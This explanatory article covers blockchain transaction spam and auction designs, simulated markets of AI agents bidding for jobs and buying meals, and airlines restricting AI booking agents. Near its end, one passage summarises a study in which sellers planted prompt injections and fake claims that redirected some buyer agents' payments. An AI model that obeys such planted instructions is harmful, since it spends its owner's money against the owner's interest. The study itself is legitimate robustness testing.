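Flashbots counted a transaction as spam if it moved no tokens and checked exchange prices at least four times. Lowering the threshold to three made little difference. The rule excludes successful arbitrage, which is useful, and it misses bots that look for other opportunities, such as loans they can liquidate. A bot could also evade the rule by moving a token.

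Flashbots designs auctions for transaction order and uses these figures to argue for one, so independent measurements are useful. The peer-reviewed *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) found that speculative arbitrage used more than half of the gas on Base and Optimism in early 2025 but paid less than a quarter of the fees. On Arbitrum, it used only about 7% of the gas. These findings support Flashbots' estimate of the scale of the problem.

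The bot with 350 failures per success was far from typical. Wang and colleagues report that 6–12% of speculative attempts on Base and Optimism led to a trade, or about one in eight to seventeen.

The same measurements suggest that Arbitrum may have had less spam because it offered bots less spare capacity at low fees. Base raised its gas target roughly tenfold after a March 2024 upgrade made it much cheaper to post data to Ethereum, and Optimism also raised its target. Arbitrum left its limit unchanged and had set a meaningful minimum fee well before spam became a widespread concern. However, three networks are too few to rule out other explanations, such as their different ordering rules.

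### Does new capacity always go to bots?

Flashbots concludes that spam has become the main limit on the growth of blockchains, because bots absorb almost all the capacity that engineers add. Wang and colleagues estimate that spam took about half of the capacity Base added between the March 2024 upgrade and early 2025. The two estimates cover different periods. Flashbots studied four months that included heavy speculation in novelty tokens called memecoins, and in its own data the gas left for other users began to grow again after February 2025, as that trading declined.

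A numerical example shows why the bots' share of new capacity can vary so much. Suppose that customers want 100 − 10f units of gas per block when the fee is f cents per unit. Opportunities worth 100 cents arise in each block, and each attempt uses one unit. By the earlier reasoning, bots send 100/f − 1 attempts. The fee settles where customers and bots together fill the block:

| Capacity | Fee (cents) | Used by customers | Used by bots | Bots' share of the added capacity |
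|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 5 | 50 | 19 | – |
| 84 | 4 | 60 | 24 | 33% |
| 129 | 2 | 80 | 49 | 56% |
| 189 | 1 | 90 | 99 | 83% |
| 294 | 0.5 | 95 | 199 | 95% |

Each further cut in fees attracts fewer new customers, because most people who want to use the network already do. But each halving of the fee roughly doubles the number of attempts bots can afford. Wang and colleagues likewise find that spam takes a growing share of each extra unit of capacity. They recommend that a network stop expanding before it has room for every customer. In the table, the final expansion serves customers who value a unit at 1 cent or less and lets in twenty times as much spam.

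A minimum fee can do the same without reducing capacity at busy times. With a minimum of 1 cent, the block in the last row would contain 90 units from customers and 99 from bots, and the rest would stay empty. The remaining customers would pay twice as much as before, but the network could spend that money on their behalf.

The bots' share of the block can stay the same if capacity grows to meet demand. Suppose twice as many customers create twice as many opportunities, and the network expands just enough to keep the fee at 2 cents. Customers then use 160 units and bots 99, so the bots' share stays at 38%. In Wang and colleagues' model, too, spam's share levels off as demand and capacity grow together. They estimate that on Base, opportunities grow roughly in line with ordinary trading, while on Arbitrum they grow faster than trading. In the example, faster growth in opportunities would raise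 the bots' share.

Base has tried both remedies. On 18 June 2025 it cut its gas target from 70 million to 50 million, which reduced ordinary activity as well as spam. Over the next 30 days, spam fell by 34% and other use by 24%, so spam's share of gas fell from 37% to 34%. Base later raised its minimum fee in several steps, and spam fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026, although other causes may have contributed.

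In the model, anyone can run a bot, and newcomers enter until no profit is left. This assumption fits poorly with a network where two operators send most of the spam. Operators with better software might keep some profit and send fewer attempts than the model predicts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such advantages but leave them out of the model.

Fees also understate the cost of spam to others. Etherscan and other blockchain indexing services announced that they would stop offering free API access to Base's data because the number of transactions had made it too expensive, so their users pay for failed attempts that they didn't send.

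### First come, first served

Until April 2025, Arbitrum's sequencer processed transactions in order of arrival. On a stock exchange, this rule leads firms to buy faster connections. A faster connection was less useful on Arbitrum because messages traveled over public networks with unpredictable delays, so bots sent several copies of the same transaction to raise the chance that one would arrive quickly. A bot whose copy arrived first took the profit, but its other copies failed and it still paid a fee for each.

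Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, calculate how many copies to expect. They assume random delays of a kind that makes a bot's chance of winning equal to its share of all copies sent. If N bots compete for a prize V and each copy costs C, then in the Nash equilibrium each bot sends

(N − 1)/N² × V/C copies.

Suppose five bots compete for 100 cents and each copy costs 2 cents. Each bot sends 8 copies, so the sequencer receives 40, of which 39 fail. The bots spend 80 cents on fees and keep 20 cents between them, an average of 4 cents each.

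Even two bots would together send 25 copies and spend half the prize on fees. So a chain can still get a lot of spam when only a few operators run bots, as on Base.

Most of the 80 cents goes to the network, so it is less of a loss than the energy the taxis wasted. The 39 useless transactions mainly waste space in the block and the work of every computer that has to process them.

### A fast lane for one minute

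On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctioned an express lane for each 60-second round. Bidders submitted sealed bids before the round, and the highest bidder won the lane and paid the second-highest bid, subject to a minimum price. During the round, the sequencer processed the winner's transactions as soon as they arrived and delayed everyone else's by 200 milliseconds.

Suppose three firms expect the lane to earn them $30, $20 and $5 over the next minute, and bid those amounts. The first wins and pays $20. During that minute, the price of a token jumps on an outside exchange, and a rival's order reaches the sequencer 150 milliseconds before the winner's. The sequencer processes the winner's order 150 milliseconds after the rival's order arrived, and the rival's at 200 milliseconds, so the winner still gets the trade. If the winner's order had arrived 250 milliseconds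 after the rival's, the winner would have lost the trade.

The head start should reduce spam because rivals have little reason to send copies that will probably lose. In the example with five bots, if a copy takes 200 milliseconds on average to arrive, Capponi and Zhu's formulas predict that the total falls from 40 copies to between three and four, most of them from the lane's owner. For each opportunity worth 100 cents, a bot would pay about 93 cents for the lane. The network's income would rise from 80 cents to almost 100, despite far lower fees.

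### Two studies of the same lane

To test the prediction, Capponi and Zhu counted duplicate transactions on Arbitrum and four other networks from February to June 2025. When a sender repeated an identical transaction within two seconds, every copy after the first counted as a duplicate. After Timeboost began, duplicates on Arbitrum fell by 0.7 standard deviations relative to the other networks. In an analysis of Arbitrum alone that adjusted for trading volume and fees, duplicates fell by about 36–44%, depending on the adjustments. Arbitrum's income also rose.

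Messias and Torres (2025) judge Timeboost much less favourably in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*. The latest version of their study covers 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million express-lane transactions up to 13 April 2026. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller, Kairos, won 99.74% of the auctions. The researchers conclude that Timeboost did not effectively reduce spam, because about 30% of the express-lane transactions failed.

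Their own figures are compatible with some reduction in failures. The share of Arbitrum transactions that failed fell from 13.83% before Timeboost to 12.61% afterwards. Express-lane transactions had a high failure rate but made up only 4.5% of the total, so they accounted for only 1.38 percentage points of the later figure. Among ordinary transactions, the failure rate fell to about 11.8%.

The studies also measure different things. A firm can use the express lane for a single order that fails because the price has moved, which adds a failure but no duplicate. Capponi and Zhu's data end after two months, before Kairos became the main buyer. Capponi and Zhu compare Arbitrum with other networks, which helps to separate the effect of Timeboost from general market conditions, whereas Messias and Torres's figures for all transactions only compare before and after. Most likely, Timeboost reduced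 duplicates at first, while many attempts in the express lane still failed.

Both measures miss some of the spam that Flashbots found on Base. When a bot reads prices, finds no profit and stops, its transaction still completes, so it is not counted as a failure. The transaction is counted as a duplicate only if the bot repeats it exactly within two seconds.

Timeboost also did little about the main reason for blind searching. Its winners mostly traded on price differences between Arbitrum and outside exchanges, which they could see before they sent an order. Even with a head start, a bot that wants to trade just behind a hidden purchase doesn't know when that purchase will come. Messias and Torres found that 89% of arbitrage between exchanges on Arbitrum took place outside the express lane, which they explain partly by the fact that the profits from such trades would not have covered the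 price of the lane.

It is not surprising that so few firms won. A trader who had left Arbitrum because of Timeboost wrote on Arbitrum's forum that smaller bidders had no chance because Wintermute could deploy far more capital in a minute. The average winner used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks in its round, although an auction is supposed to sell the lane to whoever can earn the most from it. Everyone else's transactions waited an extra 200 milliseconds throughout the round.

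### When the bidders stopped competing

Kairos bought the lane by the minute and resold it by the transaction, which appeals to traders because they can wait for an opportunity before paying. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) found that bids for a minute were only weakly related to the profit in that minute, but that bids and profits were much more closely related over an hour. Traders could apparently predict which hours would be busy, but not which minutes would be profitable.

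On 12 February 2026, Wintermute and Selini largely stopped competing in the auction and began getting access through Kairos. Over the next six days, Kairos won 99.6% of the rounds, usually at little more than the minimum price of 0.001 ether (Ethereum's currency), or a few dollars.

The price depended heavily on a second serious offer. On 17 February, an unidentified account began bidding around the clock against Kairos, and for about seven hours it offered 0.00397 ether in every round, just below Kairos's usual 0.004. In all, the account won only 13 rounds but set the winner's price in 1,238.

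On 18 February, Arbitrum tried to restore its income by raising the minimum price to 0.0075 ether. The new minimum was no higher than Wintermute's typical bid earlier in the month, but only 194 of about 10,000 rounds received a bid over the following week.

One reason may be that the 200-millisecond delay applied only when someone owned the lane. Traders bid partly to avoid being delayed behind a rival, so they don't need to bid if no rival will. In the example with five bots, each keeps 4 cents per opportunity without the lane and almost nothing with it, because nearly the entire prize goes to the auction. Traders therefore have a good reason to stay out of the auction if they can count on their rivals to do the same.

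Arbitrum returned to the old minimum on 25 February. All three main bidders then took part in most rounds, but Kairos won 78% of them, and the other two generally bid close to the minimum. The winner typically paid 14.8% of the highest bid, compared with 62.7% in early February. If the highest bid was $20, for example, Arbitrum would have received about $3 instead of $12.50.

Öz and colleagues, some of whom work for Flashbots or for Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, considered whether resale had instead made the lane more useful. If so, a wider range of traders should have appeared and total profits risen, but they found largely the same traders and similar profits, which points to weaker competition. They saw no evidence of an explicit agreement, and they could not tell whether the traders ended up better off, because payments to Kairos were not recorded on the blockchain.

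Resale may also have led transactions to compete again, this time inside the lane. Messias and Torres found that 41% of the transactions Kairos sent through it failed, the highest rate of any major winner. In one block, Kairos forwarded six transactions from different senders, and four failed. When the researchers replayed each one on its own, all six succeeded. Kairos had apparently checked them separately and missed that one trade could make another fail.

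### Priority fees and a boost for those who wait

In *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), a proposal to the token holders who govern Arbitrum, Offchain Labs recommended replacing Timeboost with priority fees, which are optional payments on top of the normal fee that move a transaction forward in the queue. The new system went live on 23 September 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*.

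Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* describes the rules. Each block lasts 250 milliseconds and has two 125-millisecond rounds. The sequencer collects transactions during a round, then processes them from the highest priority fee per unit of gas to the lowest. It processes transactions with equal fees in the order they arrived.

Suppose three bots want the same trade. Bot A offers a fee of 3 and arrives 20 milliseconds into the round, B offers 6 and arrives at 90 milliseconds, and C offers 9 and arrives at 130. B gets the trade because it offered more than A, and C missed the round by 5 milliseconds. By C's turn, the opportunity has gone. Under first come, first served, A would have won. Under Timeboost, the bot that had bought the lane for that minute would have had the advantage. As in a stock exchange's batch auction, speed now matters only near the end of a round.

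Customers who offer no priority fee could wait a long time when blocks are full. After every round, the sequencer therefore gives each transaction still in the queue a boost of

p/(2K),

where p is the priority of the last transaction it included in the previous round and K is the number of rounds per block. The boost improves the transaction's place in the queue but does not change what the sender pays.

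With two rounds per block, the boost is a quarter of p. If the last transaction to get in always has a priority of 4, the transaction of a customer who offers nothing gains 1 point of priority per round. After four rounds it also has a priority of 4, and its earlier arrival breaks the tie in its favor. The customer has waited two blocks, or half a second.

Offchain Labs may change K to any whole number from 1 to 10 during the first two years without another vote. One forum user asked that it at least be required to announce changes in advance. If K were 10, rounds would last 25 milliseconds, and the order would be closer to first come, first served. The customer in the example would still wait half a second, because catching up takes 2K rounds of 250/K milliseconds each.

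Anyone can add a priority fee to an ordinary transaction, whereas Timeboost required special software and a forecast for the coming minute. The new rule should also help programs that quote prices on Arbitrum. Under Timeboost, a program without the lane had to wait 200 milliseconds to change an outdated price, and the lane's owner could trade against that price in the meantime. Now the program can pay to put its update first.

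The financial case for the change looks reasonable too. Entropy Advisors, a firm that supported the proposal, estimated that Timeboost's annual income had fallen to about $2 million after Kairos's resale market weakened competition in the auction. It also calculated that in March 2026 Timeboost collected 1.74% of the revenue from arbitrage between exchanges on Arbitrum, while Base collected 7.34% through priority fees and Ethereum 28.83% through its auctions.

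The case that priority fees will reduce spam is weaker. Wang and colleagues' model predicts that the fees can reduce it because bots have to pay more for early positions, and spam on Base tends to come late in the block. But Base and Optimism already sorted transactions by priority fee when bots were using more than half of their gas. A bot that trades right after a customer doesn't need to be first in the block, and if the customer offers no priority fee, the bot can offer none either. Bots offering the same fee are then ordered by arrival, which again gives them a reason to send copies.

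Some forum users worried that visible bids would let traders buy just ahead of a customer and sell back at a higher price. Offchain Labs replied that pending transactions would remain hidden, which prevents this but also means that bots still have to search without seeing them. The boost may even help the bots when blocks are full, because it moves their free attempts forward along with everyone else's.

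Arbitrum's minimum fee may therefore do more than the new order to reduce spam. Wang and colleagues report that the network recently doubled it. In the first example, where the opportunity is worth 20 cents, raising the cost of an attempt from 1 cent to 2 cuts the number of attempts from 19 to 9, whichever bot gets the trade. Some newer networks, such as Monad, charge for the gas a transaction reserves instead of the gas it uses. A bot that reserves a million units in case it finds a trade, but uses only 200,000 finding that there is none, then pays five times as much for the failed attempt.

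## AI agents that bid for the same jobs

A client on a freelance platform such as Upwork can weigh each bidder's price against their reputation instead of hiring whoever replies first, so competition can bring lower prices or better work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) reports that sites such as ClawGig and Clawlancer began to offer similar marketplaces for AI agents in early 2026. Evidence on how language-model agents behave in such markets comes mainly from simulations, in which the platform's rules strongly affect whether agents compete on price, quality or speed.

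### How AI-Work chooses a winner

Chiu and colleagues built AI-Work, a simulated freelance market. In the main comparison, eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, competed with two agents that followed fixed bidding rules for 100 rounds. Up to 16 jobs of four types appeared each round, with typical budgets of $4 to $10. An agent could bid on up to five jobs and win up to three, or skip the round to train for one type of job.

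Each agent has a hidden skill for each type of job, which starts at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality of its work equals this skill, give or take about 5%. Each training session closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so the first raises the skill to 0.46.

Clients see only the agent's reputation, which combines its own results, weighted towards recent ones, with what all agents have lately achieved in that type of job. A newcomer starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.65 after one job of quality 0.8. Apart from a little random variation and the three-job limit, the platform prefers the bidder with the highest value of

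reputation^0.6 × (budget/bid)^0.4.

If an agent with a reputation of 0.6 bids $10 for a $10 job, a rival with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid less than about $7.60 to win. The standard contract pays the winner its full bid, regardless of the quality of its work.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, earned the largest share of income, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. GPT-5 earned 14% with winning bids that averaged 74%, and the margins of error overlap widely. Llama 4 Maverick earned 3.7%, less than either fixed rule.

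In other markets, Chiu and colleagues told some GPT-5 agents to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents averaged 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for agents with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. But market shares add up to 100%, so the advantage would disappear if every owner used the better prompt.

### Public bids and falling pay

Agents in AI-Work normally can't see what their rivals bid. The researchers compared this with a market that published the previous round's winning prices. Suppose an agent wins a $10 job at $8. If a rival with the same reputation sees this price, it can bid $7.90 next time, and the first agent can respond with $7.80. If prices stay secret, the loser doesn't know how far to cut its bid. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes the same tactic in a trading experiment, where agents beat the best standing offer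 by the smallest possible amount.

Chiu and colleagues tested ten versions of the market, which differed in details such as how clients weighed price and how quickly reputations changed. Public prices led to lower bids than secret ones in every version. Winning bids fell even when prices were secret, from an average of 82% of the budget at the start to 71% in the last ten rounds, but they fell about twice as far when prices were public, from 84% to 61%.

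Lower pay doesn't by itself make the service worse. As when taxis compete on fares, the client gains what the worker gives up. The harm would come from agents neglecting their skills, and Chiu and colleagues argue that price competition encourages this. Their evidence is mixed. Agents spent 19.3% of rounds training when prices were secret and 19.4% when they were public. In the last ten rounds, public prices reduced training in only five of the ten versions.

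The simulation may also exaggerate how far pay would fall, because work costs the agents nothing, so even a tiny payment is better than none. An owner who had to spend $3 on computing would gain nothing from a job that paid $3. The simulated agents undercut one another, but public prices could instead help agents collude tacitly, which is the danger with rival robotaxi fleets.

### Paying for quality

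Under the alternative contract, a worker receives its bid multiplied by the quality of its work. An agent that bids $8 and delivers a quality of 0.5 gets $4. One training session would raise its skill to 0.55 and its pay to $4.40 a job. If it usually does three jobs a round, the session costs $12 in missed income and then adds $1.20 a round, so it pays for itself in ten rounds. At a skill of 0.9, another session would cost $21.60 and add only 24 cents a round, so the agent would need 90 rounds to recover the loss. Under the standard contract, training brings in nothing until the agent can use a better reputation to get more jobs or charge more.

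The average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale, and it increased in all ten versions. Training rose from 19.3% to 23.7% of rounds, although in the last ten rounds it was higher in only four versions. The increase in training seems too small to explain why clients' benefit doubled. Part of the gain may come from clients paying less for poor work, which would help them even if no agent trained more.

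Another feature of AI-Work may weaken the effect of pay on training. An agent that bids and wins nothing automatically receives a training session for the job it wanted most. Agents can therefore improve without choosing to give up a round's income.

### Many jobs at once

A human freelancer has limited hours, but a program can do many jobs at once if its owner pays for the computing. Suppose there are 12 equally paid jobs and 12 agents that charge the same, and every client prefers the agent with the best reputation. All 12 agents have work if each can take only one job, but the top four do all the jobs if each can take three. Without a limit, the top agent does all 12 jobs, and the other 11 agents have no chance to show that they can do good work.

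Economists measure such inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one party earns everything. It is 0, 0.67 and 0.92 in the three cases above. Chiu and colleagues raised the limit from one job to eight in markets where agents acted at random, and report that inequality rose sharply when there were few types of work. More types reduced inequality because an agent needs a separate reputation for each one. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type and 0.24 with 64.

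The variety of jobs had a smaller effect with language models. In markets of 64 agents, the coefficient was 0.66 with four types of job and 0.57 with 16. These runs did not vary how many jobs an agent could take, so they don't show how much of the inequality came from working on several jobs at once. The conference summary of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes the concentration as far more extreme than among human workers, but the simulation had no human workers for comparison.

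### Buyers that take the first offer

AI-Work uses a formula to compare bids, but in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation from Microsoft, language models also do the buying. The simulation includes markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. It is told to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

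The researchers recorded which of three offers each model accepted. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the project, gives these shares:

| Buying agent's model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13% | 7% |

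The weakest bias was GPT-4.1's in the market for contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. That 4.5-fold advantage is well below the 10- to 30-fold range that Bansal and colleagues report in their summary. The percentages in the table are all consistent with 15 purchases per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

These shares show that order matters, but they don't measure how much cheaper a later offer would have to be to win. If the three offers were equally good, the buyer lost nothing by taking the first. The larger danger is how sellers would respond to buyers that favor the first offer.

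Suppose three restaurants each offer a meal for $14 that costs them $8 to make. If they reply equally fast, each wins a third of the orders and earns an average of $2 per request. A faster reply system costs $1.50 per request. The first restaurant to buy it wins every order and earns $4.50 per request. Once all three have it, each earns 50 cents, and one that gave it up would earn nothing. Cutting the price or improving the food wouldn't help a restaurant whose offer arrives second. A restaurant whose offer was sure to arrive first could raise its price to just below what the meal is worth to the customer.

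The bias may also explain why more choice made customers worse off. When restaurant searches returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. More recent work suggests that order still matters, although it tests related questions instead of repeating the experiment. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, checks models for order bias before trying to measure their preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers had a strong primacy bias, meaning they favoured options that came early. This may differ from buying before other offers arrive.

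Training may reduce such haste. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent with three possible buyers. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer with the slightly higher opening bid and captured 1.5% of the available gain. After training, it first quoted the full list price to all three to see who would pay more, and captured 84.7%. This example involves the size of opening bids, though, not their order of arrival.

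### Waiting before comparing offers

A waiting period removes the reward for being first. Suppose a customer values a meal at $20 and three restaurants make these offers:

| Restaurant | Reply time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 second | $14 |
| B | 3 seconds | $12 |
| C | 8 seconds | $10 |

An agent that takes the first offer pays $14, and the customer gains $6. If the agent collects offers for ten seconds and then takes the cheapest, it pays $10 and the customer gains $10. Restaurant A could then reply in half a second and still lose the order, because it has to charge less than $10 to win. A batch auction on a stock exchange works the same way.

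The customer has to wait longer for the better offer. If each second of delay costs 10 cents, waiting nine more seconds costs 90 cents and saves $4. Waiting a full minute would cost an extra $5.90, more than the saving. With a five-second window, the agent would miss C's offer and pay $12, so sellers would still need to respond before the deadline. Another customer might also take the last table during the wait, unless restaurants have to hold their offers until the window closes.

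Sellers should not see one another's offers during the bidding window. Otherwise, they could wait until the last moment and undercut the best offer by a cent, which would reward speed again. In the trading experiment in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, agents also set their opening offers close to the first offer they saw from the other side of the market, so an early offer can influence prices even if nobody accepts it. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses a suitable format, in which four merchants bid at the same time without seeing one another's bids. The buyer's agent should also read the offers in random order, in case it favours those at the top of the list.

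A buyer can gain by waiting rather than taking the first offer, whereas a taxi that holds back from a race gives up its chance of a fare. The buyer's owner could therefore adopt this waiting rule without anyone else's agreement. But sellers would still race if most other buyers took the first offer.

### Sellers that mislead

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could attract buyers with misleading descriptions. Some descriptions included fake awards, invented customer reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is planted text that a model may mistake for instructions. One injection was an instruction to always choose a particular restaurant, and a stronger version included an emergency announcement and a claim that competitors were under investigation.

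The models differed widely in how well they resisted manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any tactic. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but the stronger prompt injection influenced some of its restaurant payments. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection could redirect every payment to the misleading business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid such businesses more when they falsely claimed awards or popularity. The results for GPT-4.1 are less clear, because the paper groups it with the resistant models but a chart caption in Microsoft's post describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

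If buyers believe false claims, an honest restaurant loses orders and has a reason to make false claims too. Honest claims then become useless, as with the taxi's false announcements.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures a marketing message by the price premium it can offset. If an agent is as likely to choose a $23 product labelled "bestseller" as the same product at $20 without the label, the label is worth $3 to the seller. The models in the study responded to some messages and not others, with no single ranking of the models from most to least susceptible, so an owner can't assume that a model that ignores fake reviews will also ignore a fake certificate.

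### What simulated markets leave out

Magentic Marketplace doesn't simulate lawsuits, so a seller can invent a food-poisoning outbreak at a rival restaurant without legal risk. Its agents also don't learn from earlier purchases, so a cheated customer doesn't avoid the same restaurant next time. Both omissions make lying look more profitable than it might be in practice. But real sellers could also make lying more profitable by testing many false claims and keeping the ones that work, or by returning under a new name after a scandal.

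AI-Work includes reputations, but it represents clients with a formula, and they can't build lasting relationships with workers they trust. Agents don't negotiate contracts or dispute whether a job is finished, and clients can't check the work before paying. Chiu and colleagues suggest that cheap, reliable checks, such as automatic tests of software, would make reputation less important and might push agents further towards competing on price, so bids could fall faster than in their experiments.

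Neither simulation uses real money. An owner whose agent kept overpaying for dinner or working below cost would probably change its instructions, switch models or stop using it. Some of the new agent marketplaces also use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment. A buyer's agent could still choose the wrong seller there, but the seller would have to deliver something before collecting the money.

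## Booking sites that restrict AI agents

In the simulated markets, every business deals with every agent. Real businesses can refuse, and United Airlines banned AI agents from booking its flights in November 2026. Agents can burden a booking site with searches that cost it money and rarely lead to a purchase. They can also take or hold scarce places before other customers can. But companies have other reasons to keep agents out, and agents so far place very few orders.

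### What a fare search costs

A fare search often has to check current prices, free seats, fare rules and bundles before it returns an answer, as Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* explains. A news article needs no such checks, so a website can show the same one to a million readers. The travel industry tracks the work of answering searches with the look-to-book ratio, the number of searches a company handles for each booking. An airline that answers 50,000 searches and sells ten tickets has a ratio of 5,000 to 1.

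If each search costs the airline a tenth of a cent, the airline spends $20 on searches per ticket sold when there are 20,000 searches for each sale, and $200 when there are 200,000.

Suppose an agent could run another 5,000 searches and expect to find the same flight $2 cheaper. Its owner pays nothing for searches, so the agent runs them, and they cost the airline $5. The $2 only moves from the airline to the traveller, so together they are $5 worse off. The airline will try to recover the cost of the searches through its fares, including those paid by passengers who searched only twice before buying. Failed attempts on blockchains also multiply because each one costs the sender so little. Extra searches are useful when they find a flight that suits the traveller better or force airlines to compete harder on price.

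Skift also describes a theoretical model in which an intermediary loses money on every booking because agents' searches cost it $35–65 and the commission is $25–30. These figures don't come from any company's accounts.

### Where 881,000 and 200,000 come from

The best-known example of such a search involves Etihad Airways. Kiruba Shankar, the founder of an insurance technology company, wanted one ticket. He described his search on LinkedIn and later told Skift that he had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to collect 881,076 fare options from Etihad's website, covering four routes, every stopover and every date within about a month. The number is his own and cannot be confirmed independently.

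It also counts fare options, not searches. If each search returned 50 options, Shankar's agent made about 17,600 searches. At a tenth of a cent per search, that would have cost Etihad about $18, a lot for one customer but not enough to strain an airline.

The ratio of 200,000 to 1 is a forecast. Sebastien Gibergues, a consultant who had spent 25 years at the travel technology company Amadeus, reached it by multiplication in PhocusWire's *You thought 20,000 search transactions for one ticket sold was bad*, published in March 2025:

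| Step | Multiplier | Searches per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A person looks at several sites before buying | – | 20 |
| A comparison site passes each search on to its partners | 100 | 2,000 |
| Online agencies check other dates, markets and combinations | 10 | 20,000 |
| An AI assistant searches 100 times a day instead of 10 | 10 | 200,000 |

Gibergues thought the last step could come in 2025. More than a year later, Burke still put the ratio at 10,000 to 20,000 in *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture* and expected it to reach 200,000 "as early as this year". Burke, who works for the aviation data company OAG, warns readers not to take the numbers literally. He attributes the forecast to Amadeus and its rival Sabre, but the one he credits to Amadeus came from Gibergues, who wrote as an independent consultant.

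Some systems may already have higher ratios. Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches* mentions hundreds of thousands to one "in some cases". *Solving the Look to Book Challenge in the Airline Industry*, a page from TPConnects, which sells booking technology, says ratios can reach a million to one and attributes that figure to a white paper by the airline association IATA. These extreme cases do not give an industry average or show that AI agents were responsible. Gibergues estimates that the industry reached 20,000 to 1 while people were still starting every search.

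### Places that go to the best software

Popular restaurant tables, concert tickets and driving tests often cost less than many people would pay, so booking sites have to choose among customers by something other than price, usually by who comes first.

Suppose a restaurant releases ten tables at midnight and 50 people want one. If ten of them have agents that reply within a tenth of a second, those ten get every table. If all 50 have such agents, 40 still go without a table and everyone pays for an agent, as when every trading firm buys the faster connection. Anyone who tries to book without an agent then has no realistic chance.

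An agent can also block a seat without buying it, because many sites hold seats for a few minutes while a customer pays. An agent that holds five seats while its owner chooses one keeps four unneeded seats from other customers. By repeatedly renewing a ten-minute hold, an agent can keep a seat off sale for a whole day without paying. Seats then look scarcer than they are, and a pricing program might raise the fare in response, much as ride-hailing fares rise when drivers log off. Afar reports that automated searches can tie up seats, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

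### What companies changed in 2026

United's new terms, which took effect on 11 November, require any AI agent to have written permission to search, book or buy on the airline's website or app, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. The passenger contract separately prohibits using agents to make, change or service a ticket, and United says it will cancel such bookings without notice. The ban applies even if a person approves each step, and it covers bookings through travel agencies. Customers can still plan a trip with AI as long as the tool doesn't access United's website or app. In *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, Schlappig (2026) says the wording is broad enough to cover tools that search for seats bookable with air miles.

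Other companies have drawn the line in different places. The entries for Resy and Target come from Inc. Russia, which summarised several companies' terms:

| Company | Terms for outside agents | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United | None without written permission, and no agent has it yet | Security of accounts; aviation rules |
| Delta | Some identified assistants may help, but the traveller completes the purchase | Privacy |
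| Resy (restaurant tables) | Restricted, except through ChatGPT and Claude | Security; excessive load on its systems |
| Amazon | Amazon may limit or block any agent, and has blocked Meta's Muse | Agents should be open about what they are and respect its decisions |
| eBay | "Buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" need permission | – |
| Target | Approved agents only: its own and those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | – |

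Accounts of Delta's policy differ. UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, which summarises a Verge article, lists Delta among the companies that do not let agents book. news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung* says that Delta supports some interactions with assistants it can authenticate. These accounts can both be true if, as Afar describes, the agent prepares the booking and the traveller signs in to pay.

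Of the six companies, only Resy is reported to give server load as a reason for its restrictions. A company worried mainly about load would limit how many searches any program can make, whether or not the program uses AI, but United's ban covers even an agent that makes a single search.

Security is a better explanation for part of United's policy. A customer who gives an agent their password also gives it access to their miles and saved payment details, and a mistake could be expensive. But the airline could remove most of that risk by letting agents search without logging in and asking the customer to approve any payment. The legal argument covers even less of the policy. At check-in, passengers must acknowledge that their bags contain no explosives or other prohibited items, and United says an agent doing this could violate federal rules. An agent could still book the flight and leave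 that step to the passenger.

At an event in Chicago, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a commercial reason for restricting agents: "I don't want to create another middleman." The analyst Henry Harteveldt told Afar that an airline selling through someone else's agent has fewer chances to sell a better seat. The airline may lose its direct relationship with the customer, too. Airlines also worry that AI companies will eventually ask to be paid for bookings, according to remarks by JetBlue's president reported in Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*. These ordinary business interests would remain even if searches were free and agents never made mistakes.

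### Amazon v. Perplexity

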